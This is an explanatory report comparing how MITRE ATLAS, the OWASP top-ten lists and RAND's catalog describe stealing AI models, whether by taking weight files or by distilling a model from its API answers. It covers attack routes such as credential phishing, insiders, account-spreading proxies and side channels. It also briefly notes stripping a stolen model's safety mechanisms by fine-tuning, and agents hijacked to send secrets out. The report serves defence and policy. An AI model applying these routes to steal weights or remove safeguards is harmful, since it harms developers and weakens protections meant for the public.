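# How MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP Lists Treat Model Theft, Compared with Catalogs of AI Weight Theft

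## What it means to steal a model, and who catalogs the ways

Model theft means taking a trained AI model without its owner's permission. A thief can copy the file that holds its weights, or can query the model many times as a customer and train an imitation on the answers. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) and the top-ten lists of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) catalog attacks on AI systems in general, and their coverage of theft is mostly about querying. RAND (2024), an American research organization, compiled its catalog solely to help protect the weights of the most advanced models. Most of its entries concern break-ins at the developer or attacks involving its employees.

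### Weights, and where they sit

A trained neural network consists largely of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them, using a very large body of data, until the network's outputs are good enough. The developer stores the finished weights as a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model. In 2024, RAND put the size of this file in the terabytes for frontier models, which are those that match or exceed the most capable models of their time.

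The file is worth stealing because it contains the result of nearly everything that went into making it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. In the same report, it estimates that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief with the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, the layout of the network into which the numbers fit, but this is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

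RAND considers five settings in which a developer has to protect a model's weights: training, research such as fine-tuning and experiments, internal use by staff, service to the public, and use by outside organizations that run the model on their own premises. The last puts a copy on hardware that the developer does not operate. There are also stray copies, such as backups, files left over from training, and duplicates that a researcher meant to delete. The security team may not know that these exist. So far, the precedents for this kind of exposure come from other industries. Uber, for instance, kept backups of user databases in a less secure environment, and attackers found them.

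Most customers have no access to the file of weights. They use an inference API, which passes their input to the serving machines and returns the model's output. Some APIs also return the probabilities that the model assigned to each token, and some let customers fine-tune a version of the model. The weights stay on the server, but every output depends on them and so carries a little information about them. A company that sells access to the model cannot avoid releasing that information.

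### Two routes to a model

Suppose a firm trains a model to summarize court rulings and charges customers for each query. A thief who tricks an administrator out of a password and copies the weight file from a storage server has committed direct theft. Another thief could commit query-based theft by opening a customer account, submitting half a million rulings, and training a new model to produce the same summaries from those rulings. This thief uses only the model's answers, not the weight file.

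Direct theft can also happen without a network. A burglar can carry a drive out of a data center. An insider, someone with legitimate access to the developer's systems, can misuse that access on their own initiative or because someone induced them to. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. The report adds that this risk applies to many kinds of attack besides the bribery and extortion it classifies as "human intelligence".

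A thief who queries the model needs none of this. MITRE describes the attacker's access to an inference API as legitimate. The thief may be breaking the provider's terms, but uses the service much as any customer would.

The two routes call for different defences, which is why an older text of OWASP's AI Exchange, an open guide to AI security, separates them. It describes theft from a running system, theft from the engineering environment, and theft through use as "three very different attacks, with similar impacts". Encryption and access controls protect a file but do little to stop a paying customer from stealing the model through use. To counter that, a provider can cap the number of queries or watch for suspicious patterns. How similar the impacts are depends on what the thief obtains.

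A direct theft gives the thief a copy of the model that behaves like the original. The thief can run it without the provider's restrictions or monitoring, and the owner cannot get it back. RAND reported in 2024 that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly. It based that count on press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

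Querying a model can reveal part of its weights. RAND reports that researchers recovered the embedding matrices of several OpenAI models through ordinary API access. An embedding matrix is a table that links each token to a list of numbers inside the network. It makes up a small part of a large model, and nobody can run the model from it alone. Some experts RAND interviewed thought it would be very easy to recover the rest of the weights with such methods, while others thought it was obviously infeasible. It is also unclear whether a portion of the weights would be useful to a thief.

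Querying a model can also yield an imitation that has its own weights but gives similar answers. OWASP's *LLM10*, the "Model Theft" entry in the 2023–24 list for language models, warns that such a copy is never complete, partly because some of the answers the thief collects will be wrong. According to PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS data, Anthropic uncovered campaigns in February 2026 in which three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to train their own models on the outputs of its model Claude.

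MITRE's *AI Intellectual Property Theft* groups stealing a model's file with imitating the model, since either gives the thief unlimited use without paying the owner. The grouping is fair as an account of lost fees, but an imitation gives the thief the model's capability only to the extent that it matches the original. For a model that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, the loss of capability is the greater worry.

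### The catalogs and their units

ATLAS grew out of an older MITRE framework, ATT&CK, which describes how attackers behave in ordinary computer networks. According to CrowdStrike's *Introduction to MITRE ATLAS*, ATT&CK replaced ad hoc descriptions of threats with a shared model drawn from real-world activity. ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, applies the same scheme to AI. Its entries are mainly tactics and techniques. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an operation, such as getting into a network or getting data out of it, and a technique is a method of achieving that goal. In release 2026.07, MITRE lists 16 tactics and links 14 of them to a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparing an attack on a particular model.

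OWASP is an open community, staffed almost entirely by volunteers, that publishes free guidance on software security. Its Machine Learning Security Top 10, which is still labeled a draft, covers all kinds of machine-learning systems and is meant for developers, engineers and security specialists. Model theft is the fifth entry on that list (OWASP, 2023). OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications covers software built on large language models and has gone through several editions, with the current one announced in September 2026 (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026). Model theft had its own entry in 2023–24, but it is not among the ten risks of the 2026 edition listed in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

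Each entry in the LLM list is a ranked risk. Invicti, a security vendor, reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that OWASP based three-quarters of the latest ranking on a vote among practitioners and one-quarter on 7,714 recorded incidents. Prompt injection, the use of crafted text to make a model disobey its operator, came first, but it would have dropped out of the top ten on the incident data alone. The ranking therefore mainly measures what worries people who build applications on language models, and a risk can leave the list without becoming rarer. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* describes a top ten as a tool for awareness, not a complete list, and refers readers to other resources for full coverage.

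RAND's catalog is narrower, covering only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. RAND wrote it for a different audience, security teams at frontier AI companies and the policymakers who deal with them. It lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Each vector is a distinct way to advance toward reaching the weights, gaining access to them or removing them. A vector counts as successful if it directly helps the thief, even if the thief needs several others to finish the job. RAND knew of both ATT&CK and ATLAS but chose not to build on their structure, because it wanted to concentrate on weights and spare readers outside the security industry the extra terminology.

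These units do not correspond to one another, as the two thefts from the court-rulings firm show. In ATLAS, the thief with the password uses a series of techniques under separate tactics, including credential access, collection and exfiltration. In RAND's catalog, the same thief uses social engineering, and perhaps a second vector if the copy on the storage server was unguarded. In OWASP's 2023–24 list, the theft is a single case of unauthorized access within a single risk. The thief with the customer account uses one of RAND's 38 vectors, but three of the six examples of vulnerability in OWASP's entry involve collecting a model's answers to build a copy. The number of entries in each catalog is therefore a poor guide to its emphasis. Comparing which attacks each catalog covers, and in how much detail, is safer.

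### One word, several meanings

Inconsistent vocabulary is a further obstacle, and "extraction" is the most confusing term. In MITRE's *Extract AI Model*, the attacker collects a model's answers and uses them to train a separate model that mimics it. RAND's report calls that distillation and keeps "extraction" for working out the weights themselves. The meaning of "model theft" varies just as much, even within OWASP.

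| Catalog | Term | Short definition | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, machine-learning list, 2023 | Model theft | An attacker gains access to the model's parameters | Not specified |
| OWASP, LLM list, 2023–24 | Model theft | Unauthorized access to a model and its removal, including the making of a functional equivalent | Direct and query-based |
| OWASP, AI Exchange, older text | Model extraction | Training a new model on the inputs and outputs of an existing one | Query-based |
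| MITRE, ATLAS | Extract AI Model | Training a functional copy on the model's answers | Query-based |
| RAND | Model extraction | Inferring the weights from the model's answers | Query-based |
| RAND | Model distillation | Training a new model to mimic the original's behaviour | Query-based |

Even a careful author can mix these senses. RAND's report illustrates distillation with a study of what it calls "model extraction attacks", which reproduce a model's behaviour without revealing its weights. Related terms are also used inconsistently. MITRE uses "exfiltration" for the stage at which an attacker gets stolen material out, by any means, while OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* lists "model exfiltration" among the attacks that work through a model's inputs. "Inversion" usually refers to reconstructing training data from a model's outputs, but Microsoft's testing tool Counterfit uses it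 for pulling out weights.

From here on, *extraction* means recovering a model's actual parameters from its answers, and *distillation* means training an imitation on those answers, even where a catalog uses other terms. *Query-based theft* covers both. *Direct theft* means obtaining a copy of the weight file. ATLAS and the OWASP lists are *ML-security frameworks*, general catalogs of attacks on machine-learning systems. RAND's list is a *weight catalog*, which covers ways to steal a frontier model's weights. RAND uses it to derive security requirements for the developer.

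The catalogs still emphasize different attacks once the terms are settled. Each organization at least mentions the route it emphasizes less: MITRE has entries for intrusion, OWASP's 2023–24 list named break-ins and a disgruntled employee, and RAND includes extraction and distillation. But MITRE describes the querying attack step by step and refers readers to ATT&CK for theft by conventional hacking, while only two of RAND's 38 vectors are extraction or distillation. Why do catalogs that all name model theft focus on different attacks?

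## How MITRE ATLAS records model theft

ATLAS covers model theft in a dozen or so entries under different tactics rather than in a single one, so a reader has to combine them to trace a theft from the thief's first contact with a developer to the loss of the model. In release 2026.07, MITRE ATLAS (2026) contains 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques, which are narrower versions of techniques. Each entry has an identifier, such as AML.T0024 for a technique and AML.T0024.002 for one of its sub-techniques.

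Three other fields help interpret the theft entries. The first lists the platforms a technique applies to, which can be predictive, generative or agentic AI, or "Enterprise" for ordinary company systems. The second is a maturity label, which grades the evidence that a technique works or that attackers use it. The third links a technique to its counterpart in ATT&CK, if MITRE has identified one. Only 28 of the 101 techniques have such a link.

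### Theft through the inference API

The thief's first step, opening a customer account with the court-rulings firm, is Establish Accounts (AML.T0021) in ATLAS. The account provides AI Model Inference API Access (AML.T0040). A thief could also reach the model through a product built on it, which MITRE lists separately as AI-Enabled Product or Service (AML.T0047).

Exfiltration via AI Inference API (AML.T0024) covers any private information that an attacker extracts through a model's responses. Two of its sub-techniques concern training data. One is finding out whether a particular record was in the training set, and the other is reconstructing records from the model's confidence scores. The third sub-technique, Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002), is training an imitation on answers collected from the model. According to MITRE ATLAS, the attacker's motive is to avoid paying for each query. MITRE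 lists the resulting harm, AI Intellectual Property Theft (AML.T0048.004), under External Harms, along with financial and reputational damage.

Despite its name, Extract AI Model describes distillation. ATLAS has no separate entry for recovering a model's actual parameters.

MITRE describes the same procedure again, in almost the same words, as Train Proxy via Replication (AML.T0005.001). The difference is that here the attacker wants the copy as a stand-in to practice on. For instance, an attacker can adjust a malicious file until the copy of a malware detector lets it through, then send that file to the real detector. The oldest case studies in ATLAS show why this use mattered to its compilers. In one, set in 2020, Palo Alto Networks' AI researchers wanted a copy only to help them evade a detector. They used a published paper to build a model much like their company's own detector of malware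 traffic, then altered their samples until the model missed them.

In March 2026, ATLAS also added an entry for AI Service Proxies (AML.T0008.005), the infrastructure behind large distillation campaigns. These commercial services resell access to the APIs of frontier models. They spread requests over many accounts and several cloud platforms and mix the traffic of different customers, so providers struggle to tell which requests belong to a campaign. According to ATLAS, criminals also break into other people's accounts and resell the access through such services. A query-based theft can therefore depend on stolen credentials, even though the thief never accesses the weight file.

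### Theft of the weight file

A thief who tricks an administrator into revealing a password and then uses it combines Phishing (AML.T0052) with Valid Accounts (AML.T0012), the abuse of someone else's credentials. Unsecured Credentials (AML.T0055) covers passwords and keys stored in plain text files or environment variables. In AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010), the attacker tampers with hardware, software, data or a model that the victim will bring into its own systems. According to MITRE ATLAS, an attacker who gets in this way sometimes needs further access to complete the attack.

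Once inside, the thief finds the model (Discover AI Artifacts, AML.T0007), collects it (AI Artifact Collection, AML.T0035) and gets the file out (Exfiltration via Cyber Means, AML.T0025). The thief then has Full AI Model Access (AML.T0044). MITRE D3FEND's *Full AI Model Access* follows ATLAS in defining this as complete knowledge of the model's architecture, its parameters and the categories it can output. In the technique names, "artifacts" includes datasets and records of a model's use as well as models.

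ATLAS describes the two routes at very different lengths. Its description of Extract AI Model runs to about 80 words and would give a newcomer a fair idea of how to proceed. The description of Exfiltration via Cyber Means is a single sentence of 16 words, followed by a pointer to ATT&CK. The October 2026 release of ATT&CK, described in MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026), has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks alone. The ATLAS entry is short because MITRE has divided the material between its two frameworks. As a result, someone who reads only ATLAS learns little about how to steal a model, though they do learn how to imitate one.

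The entries that MITRE links to ATT&CK are more detailed, but much of the added text is not about model theft. Most of the AI material in the Phishing entry concerns attackers who use language models and cloned voices to deceive people, and the victim could be any organization, such as a bank. The Valid Accounts entry is more relevant to theft. In it, MITRE says that a stolen login may give an attacker access to more AI artifacts and may even let the attacker alter them.

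| Entry in release 2026.07 | Identifier | Route | Maturity | Link to ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Model Inference API Access | AML.T0040 | Query-based | Realized | None |
| Exfiltration via AI Inference API | AML.T0024 | Query-based | Realized | None |
| Extract AI Model | AML.T0024.002 | Query-based | Realized | None |
| AI Service Proxies | AML.T0008.005 | Query-based | Realized | T1583.007 |
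| Phishing | AML.T0052 | Direct | Realized | T1566 |
| Valid Accounts | AML.T0012 | Direct | Realized | T1078 |
| Unsecured Credentials | AML.T0055 | Direct | Realized | T1552 |
| AI Supply Chain Compromise | AML.T0010 | Direct | Realized | None |
| AI Artifact Collection | AML.T0035 | Direct | Realized | None |
| Exfiltration via Cyber Means | AML.T0025 | Direct | Realized | In the text only |
| Full AI Model Access | AML.T0044 | Direct | Demonstrated | None |
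| AI Intellectual Property Theft | AML.T0048.004 | Both | Realized | None |

The table assigns each entry to the route it mainly serves. ATLAS has many entries for direct theft, but most of them are general intrusion steps that an attacker could use equally well to take weights, customer records or source code.

MITRE ATLAS also describes a narrower set of uses for stolen weights than people worry about with frontier models. Under Full AI Model Access, the attacker takes the model to craft misleading inputs and test them offline, where the victim cannot see the attempts. That makes sense for a fraud filter or a face-recognition system, but someone who steals a frontier model is more likely to want to run it. ATLAS comes closest to covering this in LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054), which explains that an attacker with full access can fine-tune a language model to refuse less or remove its safety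 mechanisms altogether.

The release has no technique specifically for the theft of weights by an employee or a burglar. Despite its name, Physical Environment Access (AML.T0041) concerns tampering with what a system's sensors pick up.

### What the maturity labels mean

MITRE introduced the maturity labels in version 5.0.0, in September 2025. There are three, which MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines as follows:

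- *Feasible*: researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- *Demonstrated*: the technique has proved effective in a red-team exercise, meaning a simulated attack, or in a demonstration on a realistic system that uses AI.
- *Realized*: a threat actor has used the technique in a real incident against a system that uses AI.

Eleven of the twelve theft entries in the table are labeled Realized, so the labels do little to show which route is more common. An entry needs only one incident to receive this label, the highest available. The label does not indicate how often attackers succeed, how large the model was or how well the victim had protected it.

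The Realized label fits at least one case of query-based theft involving a frontier model, since the campaigns that Anthropic uncovered in February 2026 targeted Claude. The label does not indicate how close the resulting models came to the original. The two sub-techniques about training data are labeled only Feasible, so the Realized label on their parent, Exfiltration via AI Inference API, is presumably based on the copying of models.

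The labels for direct theft are easier to misread. Exfiltration via Cyber Means covers "AI artifacts or other information relevant to their goals", so stealing a training set, or even notes on how a system worked, would count. Valid Accounts is also marked Realized, but an attacker could meet that standard by stealing an API key and using it at the owner's expense. Neither label is evidence that anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights from its developer.

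Full AI Model Access is the exception, rated Demonstrated. This is a little surprising, since RAND had counted one or two irreversible leaks of leading models by 2024. The reason may be that MITRE's definition requires a threat actor and an incident directed at an AI system, and a leak by someone who received the weights legitimately may not qualify. A lower label should not reassure a developer, though. MITRE rates hardware supply chain attacks as Feasible, but an intelligence service that had carried one out would have good reason to keep it secret.

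MITRE can also give the same method different labels depending on its purpose. It labels Extract AI Model as Realized and Train Proxy via Replication as Demonstrated, although the attacker does the same thing in both.

### The replication of GPT-2

ATLAS illustrates its techniques with case studies, which MITRE classifies as either incidents or exercises. The best-known case study of a copied language model is an exercise from 2019 that fits neither route.

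In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The model could write coherent paragraphs and do rudimentary translation and summarization without being trained for those tasks. Because OpenAI feared malicious uses, it released only a much smaller version of the model and called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure.

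By the summer, OpenAI had released a version with 774 million parameters but was still withholding the largest, with 1.5 billion. Four researchers at Brown University set out to rebuild the 1.5-billion-parameter model. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explained that they wanted others to be able to build on the model and improve it. They also argued that withholding a model protects the public only as long as the model is hard to replicate.

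The ATLAS record, as PromptRiskDB reproduces it, breaks their work into steps. The researchers first collected the public documentation on GPT-2 and used it to recreate by hand the dataset that the original paper described. They then took Grover, an existing language model, and changed its objective function, the formula that defines what a model learns to do, to match GPT-2's. Finally, they trained the altered model on their dataset, starting from Grover's original settings. Their model performed about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tested, and they put its weights online for anyone to use. PromptRiskDB dates the case to August 22, 2019, just over six months after OpenAI's announcement.

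AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities that took the case from ATLAS, concludes that a malicious group with enough skill and computing power could have done the same before defenders were ready. It lists the case under "Model theft".

That label is hard to defend. The Brown team did not take OpenAI's file, and they could not have trained on the full model's answers, because OpenAI had not made it available. They worked from publications and a dataset they had assembled themselves. OpenAI lost its position as the only holder of such a model. MITRE itself classifies the case more carefully, under Train Proxy via Gathered AI Artifacts (AML.T0005.000), a technique for preparing an attack. It labels the technique Demonstrated.

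This distinction affects how many ATLAS cases count as evidence about theft. Counting every case in which someone ends up with a similar model would include the GPT-2 replication and the stand-in that Palo Alto Networks built from a paper. Both were rebuilt from published research, which involves neither direct nor query-based theft. For comparing those two kinds of theft, it is better to count only cases in which someone took a weight file or trained on a private model's answers.

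This kind of replication also calls for different defences. PromptRiskDB lists two mitigations for the technique, Limit Public Release of Information (AML.M0000) and Limit Model Artifact Release (AML.M0001), and both amount to publishing less. Encrypting every copy of the weights and capping every customer's queries would not make this replication any harder.

### Mitigations

Release 2026.07 has 37 mitigations. Two of them mention getting information about a model out through its answers as something they hinder.

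Under Predictive AI Output Obfuscation (AML.M0002), MITRE ATLAS recommends that operators return no more than the application needs. They can withhold or round off confidence scores, rankings and logits (the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities). As the name indicates, the advice is intended for predictive systems such as classifiers. A classifier can still be useful if its output is reduced to a single word. The provider of a language model can hide the probabilities of individual tokens, but it still has to deliver the text that a distiller trains on.

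Limit AI Service Query Volume and Rate (AML.M0004) would make a thief's work slower and more expensive. MITRE recommends limits for each user, API key, organization and device, with caps on both short bursts and longer-term use. It warns that attackers may get around them by spreading their requests, rotating accounts or using stolen credentials. The campaigns against Claude spread sixteen million queries over about 24,000 accounts. That is fewer than 700 per account on average, which an ordinary business customer could easily exceed. A per-account limit low enough to stop such a campaign would also stop many legitimate users.

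Two more mitigations could help a provider connect the accounts. The provider verifies users' identities and monitors their queries under Control Access to AI Models and Data in Production (AML.M0019), and records inputs and outputs under AI Telemetry Logging (AML.M0024). An analyst could then notice that thousands of apparently unrelated customers were sending similar requests.

MITRE ATLAS is much briefer about protecting the weight file. Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest (AML.M0005) calls for access controls on internal model registries and limits on who inside the company can reach production models. Encrypt Sensitive Information (AML.M0012) is one sentence long and does not cover who should hold the keys or what happens to the weights while the model is running. AI Model Distribution Methods (AML.M0017) suggests serving a model from the cloud instead of placing it on customers'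 devices. This reduces the risk that customers copy the file, but they can still query the model, so the developer still has to manage the risk that they use those queries to replicate it.

MITRE also runs D3FEND, a catalog of defensive methods funded by the US National Security Agency's cybersecurity directorate. It matches attacks to defences through artifacts, the digital objects an attack touches, such as a file or a login session. D3FEND has imported the ATLAS entries, but its pages on Extract AI Model, Full AI Model Access and Exfiltration via AI Inference API list no artifacts, so a security team that looks up these thefts there will find no countermeasures linked to them.

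### Growth since 2021

MITRE opened the ATLAS website in June 2021 with 16 tactics, 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies, according to the release notes (MITRE ATLAS, 2021). It had imported 14 of the tactics from ATT&CK, along with several techniques that it needed for the case studies.

By September 2025, version 5.0.0 had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, by the security vendor Vectra AI, cites MITRE's changelog and gives the totals two months later as 16 tactics, 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques, 32 mitigations and 42 case studies.

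In 2026 MITRE moved to monthly releases. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE and a group of member companies produced more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies in the phase of work that ended with the April updates. It names language models and agents (AI systems that take actions with limited human oversight) as a main area of expansion. A copy of release 2026.05 has 101 techniques, the same number as the July data, so the total has not grown since May. Three techniques in the July data have creation dates in June or July, so MITRE must have removed or merged three others.

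Little of this growth concerned model theft. Release 2026.07 contains 178 techniques and sub-techniques, 33 of which were created in 2026. MITRE explicitly connects only one of those 33, AI Service Proxies, with copying a model. Many of the others concern agents, such as poisoned tools that an agent might use or instructions that make it waste its owner's money. The main theft entries, including API access, Extract AI Model, Full AI Model Access, and Exfiltration via Cyber Means, all date from May 2021. MITRE has edited them since, but its description of theft by training on a model's answers is still only a few sentences long.

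MITRE did expand its coverage of the steps leading up to a direct theft, mostly by borrowing further from ATT&CK. In October 2025 it added the tactic Lateral Movement (AML.TA0015), which describes how an intruder gets from one system to another. The entry lists model registries, experiment trackers and training pipelines as systems an intruder might move to, and copies of a developer's weights are likely to be there. In the same month MITRE added OS Credential Dumping (AML.T0090), in which an attacker extracts passwords from a computer's memory. In June 2026 it added the theft of browser session cookies (AML.T0113), which could let an attacker into a model management dashboard. All three entries have counterparts in ATT&CK.

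The agent entries include a new technique, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086), in which an attacker who controls an agent makes it send secrets to an outside address, for example by email or in a shared document. MITRE rates this as Realized. It is a serious risk for passwords and confidential files, and a stolen password could later help someone reach the weights. Emails and shared documents are poorly suited to moving the weights themselves, at least for a frontier model whose file runs to terabytes.

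## How the OWASP lists describe model theft, and how that changed

Four OWASP top-ten entries cover model theft, one in the machine-learning list and three in successive editions of the list for language models. The 2023 machine-learning list defines theft as gaining access to a model's parameters. The 2023–24 language-model list covers theft both by breaking in and by querying the model. The two later editions include theft by querying as one of several harms in an entry about excessive use of a model.

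### ML05:2023

In the fifth entry of its Machine Learning Security Top 10, OWASP defines model theft as an attacker gaining access to a model's parameters. It gives one scenario, which does not involve querying the model. An attacker working for a competitor reverse engineers a company's model, either by disassembling its binary code or by obtaining the training data and the algorithm, and then recreates it.

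Disassembling a program means working backward from the finished file to the instructions inside it, so the attacker needs a copy of the file. An attacker could plausibly get one if a company ships the model in a phone app or a camera. Disassembly would not help a customer of the court-rulings firm, because that model stays on the firm's servers. The other method, training a new model with stolen data and a stolen algorithm, fits the definition poorly because the new model behaves similarly but has different parameters.

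OWASP recommends seven measures: encryption, access control, regular backups, obfuscated code, watermarks in the code and training data, legal protection, and monitoring of the model's use. Most of these protect files. Monitoring might expose a customer who is collecting answers to copy the model, and trade-secret law might help the owner sue, but the entry doesn't recommend limiting queries or returning less detailed outputs. OWASP suggests backups so that the owner can recover the model after a theft, which is odd because copying a file leaves the original in place, and every backup is another copy to guard.

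In the entry, OWASP also rates the scenario 4 for how easily an attacker could exploit it, 3 for how easily a defender could detect it and 4 for technical impact. It cautions that these figures are only a sample.

Queries and insiders appear elsewhere in the list, but in connection with other harms. Under model inversion, an attacker submits images to a face-recognition model, possibly through its API, to recover personal information. Under data poisoning, an attacker bribes the people who label training data to label it wrongly. The entry on membership inference (finding out whether a record was in the training set) mentions insiders who take bribes to interfere with data. OWASP was thus aware that attackers recruit staff, but did not connect this with stealing a model.

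### Model Theft in the 2023–24 list

The 2023–24 list for language models defines model theft more broadly. Its tenth entry, Model Theft, covers models that attackers compromise, copy or physically steal, and weights they extract to create a functional equivalent. OWASP attributes these thefts to "malicious actors or APTs". An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled group, often working for a state, that stays inside a victim's network for a long time.

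The OWASP entry opens with two direct thefts, each described in one sentence. In one, an attacker gains access to the company's model repository because the network or application security settings are misconfigured. In the other, a disgruntled employee leaks the model or related files.

OWASP describes distillation at greater length, in three of the remaining four examples. An attacker can send carefully crafted inputs and collect enough answers to build a "shadow model", a stand-in for the original. An attacker can also send many prompts on one topic and fine-tune an existing model on the answers. OWASP points out that the prompts must be specific, or the answers will be useless. Finally, an attacker can have the target model write the training examples itself, a method known as self-instruct. OWASP considers this a way around the limits of ordinary querying. Researchers had already used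 self-instruct to train one language model with another, and OWASP does not regard that use as an attack.

The last example involves a side channel, an unintended source of information about a system, such as its response time. The attacker gets past the model's input filters, carries out a side-channel attack and sends the weights and architecture to a machine they control. OWASP does not explain how getting past an input filter would open a side channel, so the example is hard to classify as either direct or query-based theft.

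The balance between the two routes depends on which part of the entry one counts. Three of the examples of vulnerability describe distillation and two describe direct theft. Of the five attack scenarios, three describe direct theft (the repository break-in, the employee, and a failure of supply-chain security controls that leaks proprietary information about the model), one describes distillation, and one describes another side-channel attack. The entry therefore leans less toward querying than ATLAS does. The two routes differ mainly in how much detail they get, since OWASP explains how an imitator would choose prompts but not how an intruder would get from a misconfigured server to the weights.

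The entry describes mostly commercial harms. A thief might launch a competing service, damage the owner's reputation or use the copy to prepare attacks on the original. OWASP cites the growing power of language models as a reason for concern, but its closest reference to someone seriously harming others with a stolen model is the phrase "unauthorized usage".

### The merger of 2025

OWASP removed Model Theft as a separate entry in the next edition, which is named for 2025 but dated November 18, 2024. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells tools for testing AI agents, OWASP merged it into Unbounded Consumption. That entry expanded Model Denial of Service, which covered attacks that overload a model.

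OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* concerns applications that let users run "excessive and uncontrolled inferences". OWASP groups disrupting a service, draining its owner's money and cloning its model in one entry because all three depend on the same class of weakness.

Four of the seven examples do not involve theft. In these, attackers flood the model with inputs of varying length, run up the owner's cloud bill ("denial of wallet"), repeatedly send more text than the model can process at once, or submit queries that need unusually heavy computation. The other three come from the old entry: collecting answers to build a partial copy or shadow model, fine-tuning another model on synthetic data, and the side-channel attack. Two of the six attack scenarios involve theft, one through synthetic data and one through a side channel.

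OWASP cut the misconfigured repository, the disgruntled employee and the supply-chain leak from both the examples and the scenarios, but some of its 15 recommended measures still relate to them. These include access controls for model repositories and training environments, a central inventory of models, and automated deployment with approval steps. OWASP therefore tells readers to guard the repository without describing an attack on it. It also recommends restricting the model's access to networks and internal services, and says this covers insider risks. That remark made more sense in the earlier edition, which had an employee among its examples.

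The entry's ten reference links cover direct theft more than its text does. The links include RAND's report on securing model weights, an article about the leak of Meta's LLaMA model, and research on stealing part of a production language model through its API. Someone who used the entry as a checklist without following the links would mostly learn to control usage, and would miss much of the material on break-ins and insiders.

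"Unbounded consumption" describes direct theft poorly. The thief who tricks the court-rulings firm's administrator into revealing a password does not need to run the model. The label suits distillation better, because an imitator usually needs many answers, but the excess may be visible only in the total, as it was in the campaigns against Claude. Those customers differed from others in what they did with the answers.

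### What the 2026 edition covers

OWASP (2026) published the current edition on August 3, a month before the press release that announced it. Citadelo, a security-testing company, reports that the document grew from 46 pages to 122. OWASP also narrowed the list's scope. Invicti explains that the list now covers models used as components of an application, while a separate list covers agents that use tools and keep memory between sessions.

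Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth place to sixth and still includes theft. In Respan's summary, the entry covers denial of service, unsustainable costs, degraded service and "model theft through cloning". Respan adds that OWASP treats extraction and functional replication as consequences of uncontrolled inference. The revised entry is mainly about cost asymmetry, where an attacker spends almost nothing to trigger expensive computation. Reasoning models make this easier because a short prompt can set off a long calculation.

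Distillation does not fit that theme very well. An imitator who pays the normal price for half a million summaries does not impose a cost out of proportion to the fee. The firm may even profit from the queries. Its loss comes later, if customers move to the imitation. The theme does fit imitators who use stolen credentials, because someone else then pays for the computation.

Sensitive Information Disclosure, in second place, is one of two other entries that bear on theft. It covers confidential or proprietary data that reaches an unauthorized channel. Respan's list of such channels includes reasoning traces, logs, response times and token log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to tokens). Log-probabilities can help an attacker work out the model's parameters, and an imitator could train a model on reasoning traces. OWASP recommends protecting all of these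 outputs as carefully as the model's answer, which would limit what a thief could collect through the API.

The Supply Chain entry, in fourth place, covers third-party models, training data and adapters (small add-ons that modify a model). SC Media describes the threat as poisoning, tampering and malicious replacement. Respan reports that the revision added cases in which a model file is not what its supplier claimed, and recommends signatures and file hashes as protection. These checks help a company avoid installing a bad model but would not stop a thief from copying the company's models. However, a compromised component could give an intruder a way in.

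These summaries give a few sentences to each entry of a 122-page document. They show that OWASP still covers theft by cloning. They don't mention break-ins or insiders, but they are too short to show that OWASP left either out.

According to Invicti, the edition also replaces the links in individual entries with one appendix that maps all ten risks to nine frameworks, including ATLAS and ATT&CK, and specifies the version of each. Including ATT&CK could matter for direct theft, because MITRE keeps most of its material on intrusion there, but that depends on which techniques OWASP links to each risk. For example, a link from Unbounded Consumption to methods of overloading a server would not help anyone protect a weight file.

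In September 2026 OWASP added a larger reference tool, the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), which connects 51 vulnerabilities from four of its lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS and the EU AI Act. Such mappings cannot remove differences in what the catalogs cover. Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026), in *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, compared 52 ATLAS case studies with the OWASP Top 10 and found substantial but uneven alignment. One gap was attackers' preparation, which ATLAS records but OWASP's categories do not capture. In a distillation campaign, preparation would include opening thousands of accounts or renting access through a reseller.

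### How OWASP ranked the risks

OWASP ranked the entries in earlier editions by community vote alone. For the 2026 edition, according to Respan, it collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, and could classify 6,639 of them (86%). It gave the incident data only a quarter of the weight in the ranking so that one year of imperfect data could not override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners.

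Suppose that the vote and the incident record each give a risk a score between 0 and 1, called V and I. With OWASP's weights, the combined score is:

S = 0.75V + 0.25I

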